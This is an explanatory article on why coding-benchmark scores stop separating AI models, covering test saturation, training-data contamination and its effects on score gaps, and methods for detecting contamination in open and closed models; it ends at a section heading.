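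The extra tests caught real errors. In one problem, the code must return the elements that two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's code sorted them but then turned the result into a Python set, which doesn't preserve order. The code happened to pass the original tests anyway. Stricter grading also changed the ranking of the 26 models in the study. WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, two openly available models, did no better than ChatGPT on HumanEval but beat it on HumanEval+.

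The models' order changed in 2023 because the lenient tests had accepted more wrong answers from some models than from others. New content or harder tasks can't explain the change, since the problems stayed the same. Frontier models now pass the stricter tests nearly as often as their predecessors passed the lenient ones, so HumanEval+ has also reached its ceiling.

More recently, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) described a task as saturated in *SEAL* when its normal score gives too little information to rank the models, for instance because many of them get the same result. They took eight strong models with similar HumanEval scores and had an AI judge compare their answers to each problem in pairs, instead of only marking each answer right or wrong. In one problem, a function has to check whether three numbers are all integers and one is the sum of the other two. The judge's criteria included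 whether the code checked all three numbers and rejected 3.0, which is a whole number but not stored as an integer.

The ranking by HumanEval score had a 0.43 correlation with the ranking from these comparisons, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relationship. With only eight models, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance. So the official scores gave little indication of which answers the judge preferred. But the judge is an AI model and may reward style or thoroughness that makes no difference to users. Chen, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a wider spread of scores doesn't prove the ranking is valid.

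### Harder problems from the same benchmark

The most direct way to test for a ceiling effect is to compare models on easy and hard problems that they were about equally likely to have seen in training. SWE-bench Verified allows this comparison because its short and long tasks come from the same twelve projects and were all public before the benchmark existed. Vals AI ran the models below in one simple harness and grouped the results by the annotators' estimates of how long each task would take. The table omits the three tasks estimated to take more than four hours.

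| Model | All 500 tasks | Under 15 minutes (194 tasks) | 15 minutes to 1 hour (261) | 1 to 4 hours (42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8% | 89% | 78% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 90% | 75% | 43% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 76.2% | 88% | 74% | 40% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.8% | 89% | 72% | 38% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 74.2% | 87% | 71% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 92% | 81% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 93% | 88% | 74% |
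| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | 97% | 95% | 98% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.4% | 97% | 95% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 98% | 97% | 90% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 fit the theory. They are one point apart on the shortest tasks, seven points apart on the middle group and 24 points apart on the longest, where Opus 4.8 solved ten more of the 42. The standard error of the 24-point gap is at most about 10 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, although with dozens of models in the full list, a few pairs would show a similar pattern by luck. The gap on the short tasks is smaller than a ceiling effect would produce. Given its lead on the long tasks, Opus 4.8 should score about 97% on the short ones when GPT-5.5 scores 92%, but it scored 93%, so it may be better at longer work in particular.

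The result is different for the models in the first five rows, whose reported scores in spring 2026 were between 80.0% and 80.8%. Their scores differ by at most three points on the shortest tasks, seven on the middle group and five on the longest, where five points is two tasks. If easy problems had hidden large differences between these models, those differences should have appeared on the longest tasks. The evidence is limited, because a score near 40% on 42 tasks has a standard error of about 7.6 points. Still, it suggests the five models had similar scores because they were about equally good at this kind of task.

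By September 2026, even the hard group was no longer hard for the leading models. Claude Opus 5 ranked first overall but solved only 38 of the 42 longest tasks, while DeepSeek V4 Pro solved all of them. A four-task difference is too small to show which model is better at long work. The benchmark has only three harder tasks, and all the leading models solved them, so they can't settle the question. Vals AI has stopped running new models on the benchmark because the scores no longer separate them.

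Contamination may not affect short and long tasks equally, because a model can probably recall a two-line fix more easily than a 50-line one. If so, scores would spread more on long tasks partly because short ones are easier to remember, and grouping tasks by time would not completely separate ease from contamination.

### The same problems in other programming languages

Models can also score alike because a test covers too little, even when none is near the maximum score. HumanEval, MBPP and SWE-bench Verified use only Python. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 openly available models in twelve languages on contest problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that keeps adding new ones. It converted every problem so that a program reads its input as plain text and prints its answer, which lets the same hidden tests grade all twelve languages. The main results are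 averages over ten runs on problems from February to May 2025.

Four of the models scored within three points of each other in Python:

| Model | Python | C++ | Rust | Average of 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 66.3% | 68.0% | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 64.4% | 44.2% | 2.8% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 64.0% | 65.7% | 51.7% | 53.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 63.6% | 65.7% | 61.9% | 59.8% |

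DeepSeek-R1 and OpenReasoning-Nemotron differ by less than two points in Python, but their average scores are 40 points apart. Rankings near the top also changed. Qwen3-235B-Thinking led GPT-OSS-120B in Python by 74.0% to 71.1%, but GPT-OSS-120B led in Rust by 70.5% to 47.7% and had the higher average.

The problems were the same in every language, so neither their age nor their difficulty can explain this. The models mostly differ in how much they learned about each language. A few failures may come from input and output formatting instead, since a program that solves the puzzle but prints the answer incorrectly gets no credit. None of the 24 models was a closed frontier model, and the newest date from 2025, so the results don't show that today's leaders differ this much. They do show that a close result in Python is poor evidence that two models are equal in other languages, so scores in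 Rust are more useful for choosing a model for a Rust project.

### Tests that are both harder and newer

Many benchmark designers have responded to high scores by writing harder problems. Models' scores often differ more on these, but new problems are also less likely to be in the training data, so the wider gaps don't show whether the old test was too easy or contaminated.

PythonSaga is an early example. After finding that HumanEval and MBPP were mostly easy, Yadav and colleagues built a set of 185 problems, two-fifths of them medium and two-fifths hard. They took the problems from well-known practice websites and rewrote them by hand. For example, a standard exercise about finding the longest stretch of text without a repeated letter became one about a row of cars at a show, with no brand appearing twice. GPT-4 solved 12.4% at the first attempt and GPT-3.5 solved 7.2%. The problems were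 harder than HumanEval's, but the new wording also made memorised answers harder to use, and the results don't show how much each factor lowered the scores.

PythonSaga was too hard to separate the open models well. All 14 scored between 0.2% and 4.1%, even though the test was designed to spread models out. With ten tries per problem, their scores ranged more widely, from 1.5% to 15.1%.

Other benchmarks from 2024 also changed difficulty and content together. EvoEval used GPT-4 to turn HumanEval problems into different and often harder ones. BigCodeBench asks for programs that combine functions from many libraries, a skill HumanEval hardly tests. LBPP consists of newly written Python problems meant to be less basic than MBPP's.

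The same problem affects comparisons between current models. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 80% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 64.6% on SWE-Bench Pro, a gap of about 15 points. On SWE-bench Verified, Vals AI reports the reverse order and a gap of about one point, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2% and Claude Fable 5 at 95.0%. Harder tasks on SWE-Bench Pro are a likely reason, but the newer test also has different problems in more languages, and its scores don't all come from the same harness.

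Harder benchmarks don't always separate models more. *Introducing FrontierCode*, from Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, describes a benchmark that requires solutions to meet the standards of a project's maintainers. On its 50 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7%. Opus 4.8 has a clear lead, but GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are only 1.6 points apart, less than half of their 3.8-point gap on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Verified was too easy for those two models, and FrontierCode's hardest tasks may be too hard to separate them.

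## How do test problems get into training data, and what does that do to scores?

Even on a test hard enough to separate two models, contamination can narrow or widen the gap between their scores, depending on how many of the test problems were in each model's training data and how much each model learned from them.

### Routes into the training data

The simplest route is for the training data to include a copy of the benchmark. Developers train models on code from GitHub, where many people store copies of test files. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (Matton, Sherborne and colleagues, 2024) found the text of every HumanEval problem on GitHub at least 43 times, with a median of 99. Copies also get into training data by mistake. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) found exact copies of at least 49.5%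 of ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle benchmark, in the openly available training data of the model Olmo 3. Olmo's developers had reported a ZebraLogic score, and they have since corrected the error.

Some problems, including SWE-bench's, were public before anyone made a benchmark from them, so a model can learn them from the original source without training on the benchmark's files. In *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) also found test questions in blogs and papers that quoted them as examples, and in online quizzes and newer benchmarks that reused them.

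Testing a model can also leak problems into training data. A company that sells access to a model receives the test problems whenever a customer runs a benchmark on the model. If the company later trains on a sample of customer requests, that sample may include the test problems, sometimes in a new format or wording that filters miss.

Synthetic data, which one AI model writes to train another, can reproduce test problems even when nobody meant to copy them. Short, self-contained programming exercises can vary only so much, and synthetic data sets often contain tens of thousands or even millions of them. Matton and colleagues found many equivalents of HumanEval problems in evol-instruct, a popular set of about 110,000 coding requests. When they added evol-instruct to the training of Command R, a model from their company, Cohere, its HumanEval score rose by 9% and its MBPP score by 2%.

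The same training made no difference on LBPP, a set of 161 new problems that Matton and colleagues commissioned. Experienced competitive programmers wrote these problems from scratch or took inspiration from textbooks that were not freely available online. Reviewers rejected about a third of the proposals because they were unoriginal, too easy or unclear. The lack of improvement on LBPP suggests that evol-instruct taught Command R to solve exercises like those in HumanEval rather than to program in general. But LBPP is also harder, so practice on easy exercises might not have helped anyway.

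A developer can also raise a score without any test problem entering the training data. Companies produce many versions of a model and may keep the one that does best on well-known benchmarks, even if its result was partly luck. Matton and colleagues compare this to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries different analyses until one gives a significant result. Choosing training text that resembles a benchmark can raise scores too. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and trains a model on the highest-ranked ones. The model does better on those benchmarks, although even the top documents are only moderately similar to the questions.

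Finally, developers train models on many tasks of the same kind as those in the test. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) uses 1,535 such tasks to train models for command-line work. The paper checks them for contamination by looking for shared passages, similar wording and matching meaning in 3,251 test questions from 12 groups of benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench. A check like this can find copies, but a model that has practised on hundreds of command-line tasks will still be better prepared for Terminal-Bench than one that hasn't. If the practice also helps with real command-line work, the higher score reflects a useful skill.

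### What searches of training data have found

Most developers of frontier models keep their training data secret, but researchers can look for test problems in the large public collections that other developers use. Their results depend heavily on what they count as a match.

Xu and colleagues searched collections of text totaling 46 terabytes, most of it from web pages, for exact copies of test questions. Their software uses a compressed index of the text to find any phrase within seconds. They cut each question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and called it "dirty" if at least 80% of the pieces appeared in a collection. By this standard, no collection contained more than one of HumanEval's 164 problems, seven of 500 from MBPP or one of 500 from SWE-bench. In contrast, 27.7% of a sample from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was dirty in one collection.

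Exact search misses a lot of contamination. Xu and colleagues searched only for the questions, so they would have missed a solution or gold patch that appeared on its own, as well as a thoroughly reworded question. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), a search program that also matches similar words, flagged 36 test questions that exact search had missed.

In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) searched for the solutions instead. Two programs can do the same thing with different names and layout, so the researchers measured similarity in two ways and used the higher score. One method counts the single-character edits needed to turn one program into the other. The other uses Dolos, a tool for catching plagiarism in programming classes, which compares the structure of the code and ignores names and layout. Dolos is slow,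 so for each solution they ran it only on the 500 programs with the most similar text.

Each method catches matches that the other misses. One MBPP solution checks whether all the numbers in a list are different with `len(data) == len(set(data))`. The Stack, a large collection of GitHub code, has a function that does the same check on a graph. The two programs score 79 out of 100 for text similarity and 93 for structural similarity. Another program in The Stack is almost identical to an MBPP solution, but most of it is in comments, which a computer ignores, so it scores 91 for text and 0 for structure.

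Riddell and colleagues called a solution "seen" if it had a perfect score by either method. In The Stack, 18.9% of HumanEval solutions and 20.8% of MBPP solutions were seen. In the Pile, an older collection of text and code, the figures were 12.2% and 3.6%. The Pile's text dates from 2020 or earlier and both benchmarks appeared in 2021, so the matches there must be programs that people had written for other reasons, not copies of the benchmarks. Some perfect matches solve different problems. For example, an MBPP solution that counts the positive numbers in a list got a perfect structural match with a function in The Stack that counts the numbers at or below zero.

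Training data can contain near-duplicates of test problems, which are texts that state the same problem or solution in other words or code. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) searched for them by converting texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings. They then had GPT-4 judge whether the closest texts stated the same problem. They found near-duplicates of 21 HumanEval problems (12.8%) in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 exercises that an OpenAI model generated. For example, one HumanEval problem asks for the sum of the numbers from 1 to n, and its solution is `sum(range(n + 1))`. CodeAlpaca has the same task with a different function name and a loop in the solution. A standard filter that looks for shared sequences of ten words or symbols would not help much. Yang and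 colleagues tried one on 100 reworded HumanEval problems, and it caught none.

Spiesberger and colleagues used a broader definition. They searched a 1% sample of Olmo 3's main training text and all the data from its later training. An AI judge counted a text as a near-duplicate if it stated the same task or a more general one, or if it supplied the key idea for the solution. By this standard, every MBPP problem had a near-duplicate, as did 76% of problems in a test set from the contest website CodeForces. None of the standard filters they tried, including those that developers had described for GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, removed more than 6.5% of the near-duplicates.

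| Search | Training text | What counts as a match | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Web pages from early 2025 | Question appears almost word for word | 0–0.6% | 1.0–1.4% |
| Riddell and colleagues | The Pile | Solution has the same text or structure | 12.2% | 3.6% |
| Riddell and colleagues | The Stack | Solution has the same text or structure | 18.9% | 20.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | Sample of The Stack | GPT-4 judges the problem to be the same | 18.9% | – |
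| Spiesberger and colleagues | Olmo 3's data | Same task, a more general one or the key idea | – | 100% |

The broadest definition counts near-duplicates as contamination, which is debatable. One near-duplicate in Olmo's data is a function that flattens a nested list, which is also an MBPP exercise. A person who learned to do this from a textbook would not be cheating on the test. The 100% figure may be due more to MBPP, which consists of common beginners' exercises, than to Olmo. A high MBPP score still shows that a model can write common functions, but it is weak evidence that the model can solve unfamiliar problems.

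### Are familiar problems also easier?

Riddell and colleagues ranked the MBPP problems by how closely their solutions resembled programs in the training data. StarCoderBase, an open model trained on The Stack, solved 72% of the most familiar tenth and 22% of the least familiar tenth. Pythia, trained on the Pile, solved 40% and 8%.

These differences overstate the effect of contamination if familiar problems are also easier. People write simple programs more often than complicated ones, so simple test problems are more likely to have matches in the training data, and a model is more likely to solve them without having memorized them. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have near-duplicates.

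Suppose a model would solve 350 of 500 test problems, or 70%, without having seen any of them. Then 200 fairly easy problems leak, of which it would have solved 180 anyway. If it remembers every leaked solution, it solves all 200 of those problems (100%) and 170 of the other 300 (57%). The two rates differ by 43 points, but memory has added only 20 solved problems, which raises the score on the whole test by four points, from 70% to 74%.

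A model may do better on problems that appear in its training data because it has seen them or because they are easier. To find out which, Riddell and colleagues compared models trained on different data. The Stack, which StarCoderBase was trained on, contains perfect matches for 104 MBPP problems. StarCoderBase solved 71.2% of these and 33.8% of the rest. CodeGen-NL, which was trained on the Pile, solved only 11.5% of the 104, less than its overall score of 19.6%. The 104 problems were evidently not easy for a model that had not seen The Stack, so StarCoderBase probably did better on them because it had.

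The same check doesn't work for HumanEval. Twenty of HumanEval's problems have matches in The Pile, and 16 of those also have matches in The Stack, so both models had probably seen them. CodeGen-NL solved 60% of the 20 and 8% of the rest. It could have done better on the 20 because it had seen them, because they were easier, or both.

Riddell and colleagues also recalculated each model's scores without the problems whose solutions scored above 80 for similarity to its training data. On MBPP, StarCoderBase originally scored 41.6% and Pythia 17.8%. Removing those problems reduced the gap from 23.8 points to 13.9, which suggests that contamination had exaggerated StarCoderBase's lead. But the removed problems differed between the models, so the two were no longer scored on the same problems. On HumanEval, the same procedure reduced the gap only from 20.7 points to 18.3.

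### How memory hides a gap or creates one

A simple formula shows how contamination can change the gap between two models. Suppose a model can solve a share a of the problems unaided, and memory rescues a share m of those it would otherwise fail. Its score is then

S = a + (1 − a)m.

The model fails only the problems that it can neither solve nor remember, which are a share (1 − a)(1 − m) of the test. If memory rescues the same share for two models with abilities a₁ and a₂, the gap between their scores is

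S₁ − S₂ = (1 − m)(a₁ − a₂).

With m = 0.6, only 40% of the real gap remains. If m differs between the models, contamination can also reverse their order or give two equally able models different scores.

| Solved unaided | Share of failures rescued by memory | Scores | Lead of the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 0 for both | 70% and 50% | 20 points |
| 70% and 50% | 0.6 for both | 88% and 80% | 8 points |
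| 70% and 50% | 0.2 and 0.6 | 76% and 80% | −4 points |
| 60% and 60% | 0.2 and 0.5 | 68% and 80% | −12 points |

In the third row, the better model fails 24% of the problems (0.3 × 0.8). The weaker model scores higher if it solves from memory more than 52% of the problems it would otherwise fail.

The formula assumes that memory never lowers a score, but a model could recall the solution to a similar problem and give the wrong answer. It also treats a as fixed, but if near-duplicates teach a model something it can use on other problems, its ability rises too. Using the same m for two models assumes that memory turns the same share of each one's failures into passes. Equal exposure doesn't guarantee this, because one model may remember more of what it saw. The value of m is usually smaller than the share of the test that leaked. In the invented example with 500 problems, 40% of the test leaked,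 but memory turned only 20 of 150 failures into passes, so m was 0.13.

Some results on LBPP look as if some models had memorized more of HumanEval than others. Matton and colleagues list Mistral Large at 92% on HumanEval, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 88%. On LBPP, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led by 64% to 50%. The four-point lead on HumanEval could be due to chance, but a 14-point gap on 161 problems is more than three standard errors by Wang's rule of thumb. Mistral Large may have learned more of HumanEval in training, or HumanEval may have been too easy to show that Claude was better. Because LBPP is both newer and harder than HumanEval, comparing the scores can't show which explanation is right. Across all 28 models, scores on the two tests were strongly correlated, so the models ranked in mostly the same order on both.

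### Training on the test on purpose

Researchers can measure the effect of contamination more directly by adding test problems to the training data. Yang and colleagues did this with two sizes of CodeLlama, an open coding model, which have 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). They trained each model further on either HumanEval itself, a reworded Python version of it, or a translation of it into the programming language C.

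| Extra training | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 36.0% | 3.1 points |
| HumanEval in C | 45.7% | 48.2% | 2.5 points |
| Reworded HumanEval in Python | 67.7% | 81.1% | 13.4 points |
| HumanEval itself | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

After training on the reworded problems, the larger model scored 14 points higher than GPT-4, which scored 67.0% at the time. A 13-billion-parameter model trained the same way scored about as high as GPT-4 on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Despite these scores, the small models were not as capable as GPT-4.

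The gap between the two CodeLlama models shrank in two cases and grew in another. With the C translation, each model solved 19% of the problems it had previously failed, and the gap fell from five problems to four. The formula predicts this, although such a small change could be due to chance. With the reworded Python version, the smaller model solved 52% of the problems it had previously failed and the larger one solved 70%, so the gap grew to 22 problems. The gap disappeared when both models learned the actual test perfectly.

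This contamination was concentrated at the end of training, while most accidental contamination is mixed into a huge amount of other text. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues recreated the more common case by training small models from scratch. They divided questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks into groups with the same mix of benchmarks, kept one group out of the training data and inserted the others 4 to 144 times. Because the groups had the same mix, differences in their scores are unlikely to come from some questions being easier. None of the seven benchmarks tested coding.

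| Times each question appeared in training | 124 million parameters | 1.6 billion parameters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.2% | 52.1% | 9.8 points |
| 4 | 48.1% | 67.6% | 19.5 points |
| 12 | 56.9% | 82.3% | 25.4 points |
| 144 | 96.5% | 95.4% | −1.1 points |

When test problems appeared four times in the training data, the smaller model solved 10% of the problems it would otherwise have failed, while the larger model solved 32%. The larger model learned more from the same exposure, so light contamination doubled its lead. Heavy contamination eliminated the lead because both models had then learned nearly all the answers. Frontier models are far larger and may differ less in size, so these numbers don't apply to them directly. But they show that contamination reliably narrows gaps only when both models have learned most of the test.

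### How quickly does the effect fade?

Models can also forget test questions as training continues. Bordt and colleagues inserted questions early in the training of their smallest model and then continued with new text. After about 100 more tokens per parameter, five times what a well-known guideline recommends for training, the model did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on questions it had never seen. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment in another training run and also found significant forgetting.

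Bordt and colleagues found the same effect in a larger model, OLMo-7B. They took a partly trained version and trained it four times on every question from four benchmarks, which raised its scores by an average of 17 points. They then continued the normal training for 13% of the remaining time, and 87% of the gain disappeared.

Models forget training data partly because of weight decay, a common training technique that slightly shrinks a model's parameters at every step. Step i multiplies the parameters by 1 − γᵢλ, where γᵢ is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay, so the direct contribution of an earlier update shrinks by the product of these factors over every later step. In the experiments, models forgot even faster than this product predicts. Using the product as a rough guide, Bordt and colleagues estimated that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the data from the first 40%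 of its training, and Meta's Llama 3 405B the data from the first 10%.

A few copies of a test that appear early in a long training run may have no effect on a model's score. This is less reassuring for coding benchmarks, because questions spread evenly through training had the strongest effect, and a benchmark with dozens of copies on GitHub is likely to be spread out that way. Developers also usually train a model on exercises and worked solutions near the end, when little training remains in which the model could forget them.

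### When near-duplicates teach more than the answer

Spiesberger and colleagues tested the effect of near-duplicates at this later stage. They trained Olmo 3 on either exact copies or near-duplicates of half of the MBPP problems, with worked reasoning by Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model. They then tested it on both halves and on HumanEval.

| Extra training | MBPP problems in the training half | Other MBPP problems | HumanEval |
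|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Near-duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

Exact copies mostly helped with the half of the problems the model had seen. Near-duplicates helped about equally with both halves and raised the HumanEval score by almost 12 points. The standard errors are between three and four points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Still, the pattern suggests that exact copies taught the model particular answers, while near-duplicates gave it practice at writing short functions. Claude's reasoning alone can't explain the difference, because the exact copies also came with it.

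On two other benchmarks, both about reasoning, near-duplicates did not improve scores on related tests. To imitate a natural amount of contamination on one of them, MuSR, Spiesberger and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 examples, including four near-duplicates of each of 125 test questions. These models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 questions than models trained on clean data. For Olmo, part of this difference arose because the clean model's score fell.

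Developers commonly correct for contamination by removing the leaked problems and reporting the score on the rest. That score may still be too high, because training on the leaked problems also helped the model solve the others.

### Giving every model the same practice

One way to correct for differences in how much models have been trained for a test is to give them all the same training before comparing them. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tried this with 56 open models. Among models trained with the same amount of computation, those from after November 2023 scored 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The researchers then trained every model on the same large set of similar questions. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the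 difference on both tests fell to about half a point, which was not statistically significant.

Memorised test questions probably did not cause the newer models' original lead. On two other benchmarks, newer models did no better than older ones when the software checked which answer the model gave the highest probability. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues made the same questions multiple-choice, as in MMLU, the newer models took the lead. The newer models must therefore have been better at the format.

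Equal practice also makes different tests rank models more similarly. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) ranked 61 open models on 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Practice raised the average tau from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on an average of 76% of pairs before practice and 88% after.

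Suitable practice questions are hard to find for some tests. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, therefore let models practise on the test questions without seeing the answers, apart from one worked example. The training rewarded a model for giving its own most frequent answer over many attempts. Before this practice, versions of an open mathematics model that had been given extra training in reasoning scored an average of 27 points higher than the original. Afterwards, the gap almost disappeared, although one version that had learned from the answers of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, remained ahead.

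Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. But their practice method resembles the training that some of the special versions had already received, so it may have taught the original model the same skill rather than shown that it already had it. People who use a model without further practice also care how well it works as released, and Zhang and colleagues agree that ordinary tests are still useful for measuring that.

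The main results of these three studies don't come from coding benchmarks, and they all involve open models, which outsiders can train further. For most frontier models, only the developers could run the same comparison.

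## How can contamination be detected in a model whose training data are secret?

Outsiders who cannot search a model's training data have to look for signs of contamination in the probabilities the model calculates, in what it can recite, or in how its answers change when a tester changes the problem. All of these signs are ambiguous, because a good model can sometimes write the original fix without having seen it.

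### Unusually predictable text

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Training raises the probabilities of the texts in the training data, so a text that a model finds very predictable may be one it has seen. The simplest test averages the logarithms of the probabilities of all the tokens in a text. Min-K%, a popular variation, uses only the least likely ones, for instance the lowest 20%:

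Min-K% = (1/m) Σ log p(token), summed over the m least likely tokens.

A text that is new to a model usually contains a few unlikely words, even if most of it is predictable. Suppose a question has ten tokens and the two least likely have probabilities of 0.001 and 0.01. Their logarithms are −6.9 and −4.6, and the score is the average, −5.8. If the model had seen the question in training, those tokens might have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, for a score of −2.0. The tester flags texts that score above some threshold. This method causes false alarms for formulaic questions, which are predictable anyway, and misses questions that the model saw in different words.

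Testers need the model's token probabilities to do this. Companies that sell access to their models often don't supply them, so researchers study the method on open models. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, deliberately contaminated two open models by training each on worked solutions to half of the questions in six mathematics and science benchmarks. They kept the other half for comparison. Qwen2.5-7B then averaged 47.2%, compared with 38.4% after the same training without the test questions.

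Each detection method's score is the chance that it rates a random question the model saw in training as more suspicious than a random one the model had not seen. Guessing would score 50%. Min-K% and two similar tests scored about 73%, so they worked to some extent.

Developers usually follow this kind of training with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training makes its successful answers more likely. A short run of reinforcement learning on clean problems cut the figure for one of the three tests from 75% to 61%, and after a longer run of 156 steps, all three were close to chance. Yet the contaminated model kept most of its unfair advantage after the short run, scoring 45.6%, while a clean model with the same reinforcement learning scored 40.5%.

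Wang and colleagues traced the effect to clipping, a feature of many reinforcement learning methods that limits how much any one answer can change the model. A model more often reaches the right answer by an unusual route on unseen questions than on seen ones. Clipping reduces the influence of those answers, so the model's typical answers to unseen questions become more predictable, until they look like its answers to seen ones. With clipping switched off, the figure fell only from 75% to 73%. Four more rounds of ordinary training on clean data did not hide the contamination either, so extra training alone can't explain the result.

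Contamination was even harder to detect in models that had already learned to reason. A final round of training on test questions raised a small DeepSeek reasoning model's average score from 48.4% to 60.1%, yet almost all of the ten detection methods performed close to chance. The model had also become more confident on unseen questions from the same benchmarks. These experiments used small models and no coding tests, but developers of advanced reasoning models use much longer runs of reinforcement learning, so a negative result from Min-K% would be weak evidence that a frontier model is uncontaminated.

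### Signals from inside the model

Another approach is to examine how a model's answer forms. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and applying its final step early shows which answer is most probable at each layer. *LogitTrace* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this with mathematics problems and four open models. It recorded 24 numbers at each layer: the probabilities of the ten digits, how evenly the probability was distributed, the highest probability, and the change in each of these from the previous layer. It then trained a small neural network on these numbers to classify problems as contaminated or clean. The models tended to settle on an answer in earlier layers when a problem was contaminated than when it was clean.

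The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The first number is the share of contaminated problems each method detected, and the number in brackets is the share of clean problems it wrongly flagged.

| Version of the problem | LogitTrace | Average token probability | Exact completion of the problem's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.6% (5.6%) | 87.6% (1.1%) | 100% (11.6%) |
| Reworded | 63.1% (2.2%) | 29.2% (0.4%) | 16.7% (3.7%) |
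| Translated into French | 20.0% (1.5%) | 10.8% (0.7%) | 12.2% (2.6%) |

Exact completion has a perfect score in the first row because He and colleagues defined a problem as contaminated if the model could complete its text exactly. The contaminated problems in the comparison are therefore only those the model had learned very well. The contaminated and clean problems also came from different benchmarks, so the network may partly have learned to tell the benchmarks apart.

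An experiment with deliberate exposure partly answers that objection. The researchers trained a model on problems that the detector had classified as clean, then ran the detector again. The share it flagged rose from 2.2% to 45.1%, which shows that it responds to exposure itself. But after training, the model could reproduce 78.5% of the problems on its first try, so the detector missed many that the model had memorized. LogitTrace also relies on the probabilities of digits, so it would need different measurements for code.

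### Asking a model what it remembers

In a memory probe, researchers prompt a model for details of a test problem that it could have learned only in training. They only need to be able to send the model messages, so the method works on closed models.

OpenAI automated the process for its 2026 article on SWE-bench Verified. For each problem in the benchmark, it used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had the problem's ID, description, gold patch and hidden tests, and it had 15 turns to try different approaches. It could also write the opening words of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much the reply revealed about the problem beyond what was in the prompt. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away, and OpenAI then manually reviewed the examples it published.

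One of the recovered fixes is the Django patch that stops usernames from ending in a line break. Gemini 3 Flash received only the problem's ID and a request for its text and gold patch. It named the right file, gave the right line numbers and wrote the change correctly:

```diff
- regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+ regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
```

GPT-5.2 reproduced a two-line fix to Django's login code when given a problem ID and part of a sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment and the four lines of code below it from Astropy, an astronomy library. The Astropy example is weaker evidence than it looks, because the gold patch deletes those lines. They were in the public library before the fix, so reproducing them shows that the model was trained on an old version of Astropy, but not necessarily on the patch.

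OpenAI concluded that all three models had been trained on at least some of the problems and solutions. It published examples but no overall rates, so we can't tell from the probe which model had been trained on the most of them. On SWE-Bench Pro, the same procedure found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch, though a model may still have retained the idea behind a patch it can't reproduce.

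Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, used human experts instead of GPT-5. The experts divided each issue into pieces and revealed them to the model one round at a time, from general to specific, without ever showing it the project's code. For every model tested, they found clear signs of leakage in more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified. The models recalled actual lines of the patch or details of the tests in a much smaller share, above 18% for each model. The larger figure includes cases where a model only named a file or function that the prompt had not mentioned. A developer who knows Django well could often do that without having seen the fix.

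### Can a model find the bug without seeing the code?

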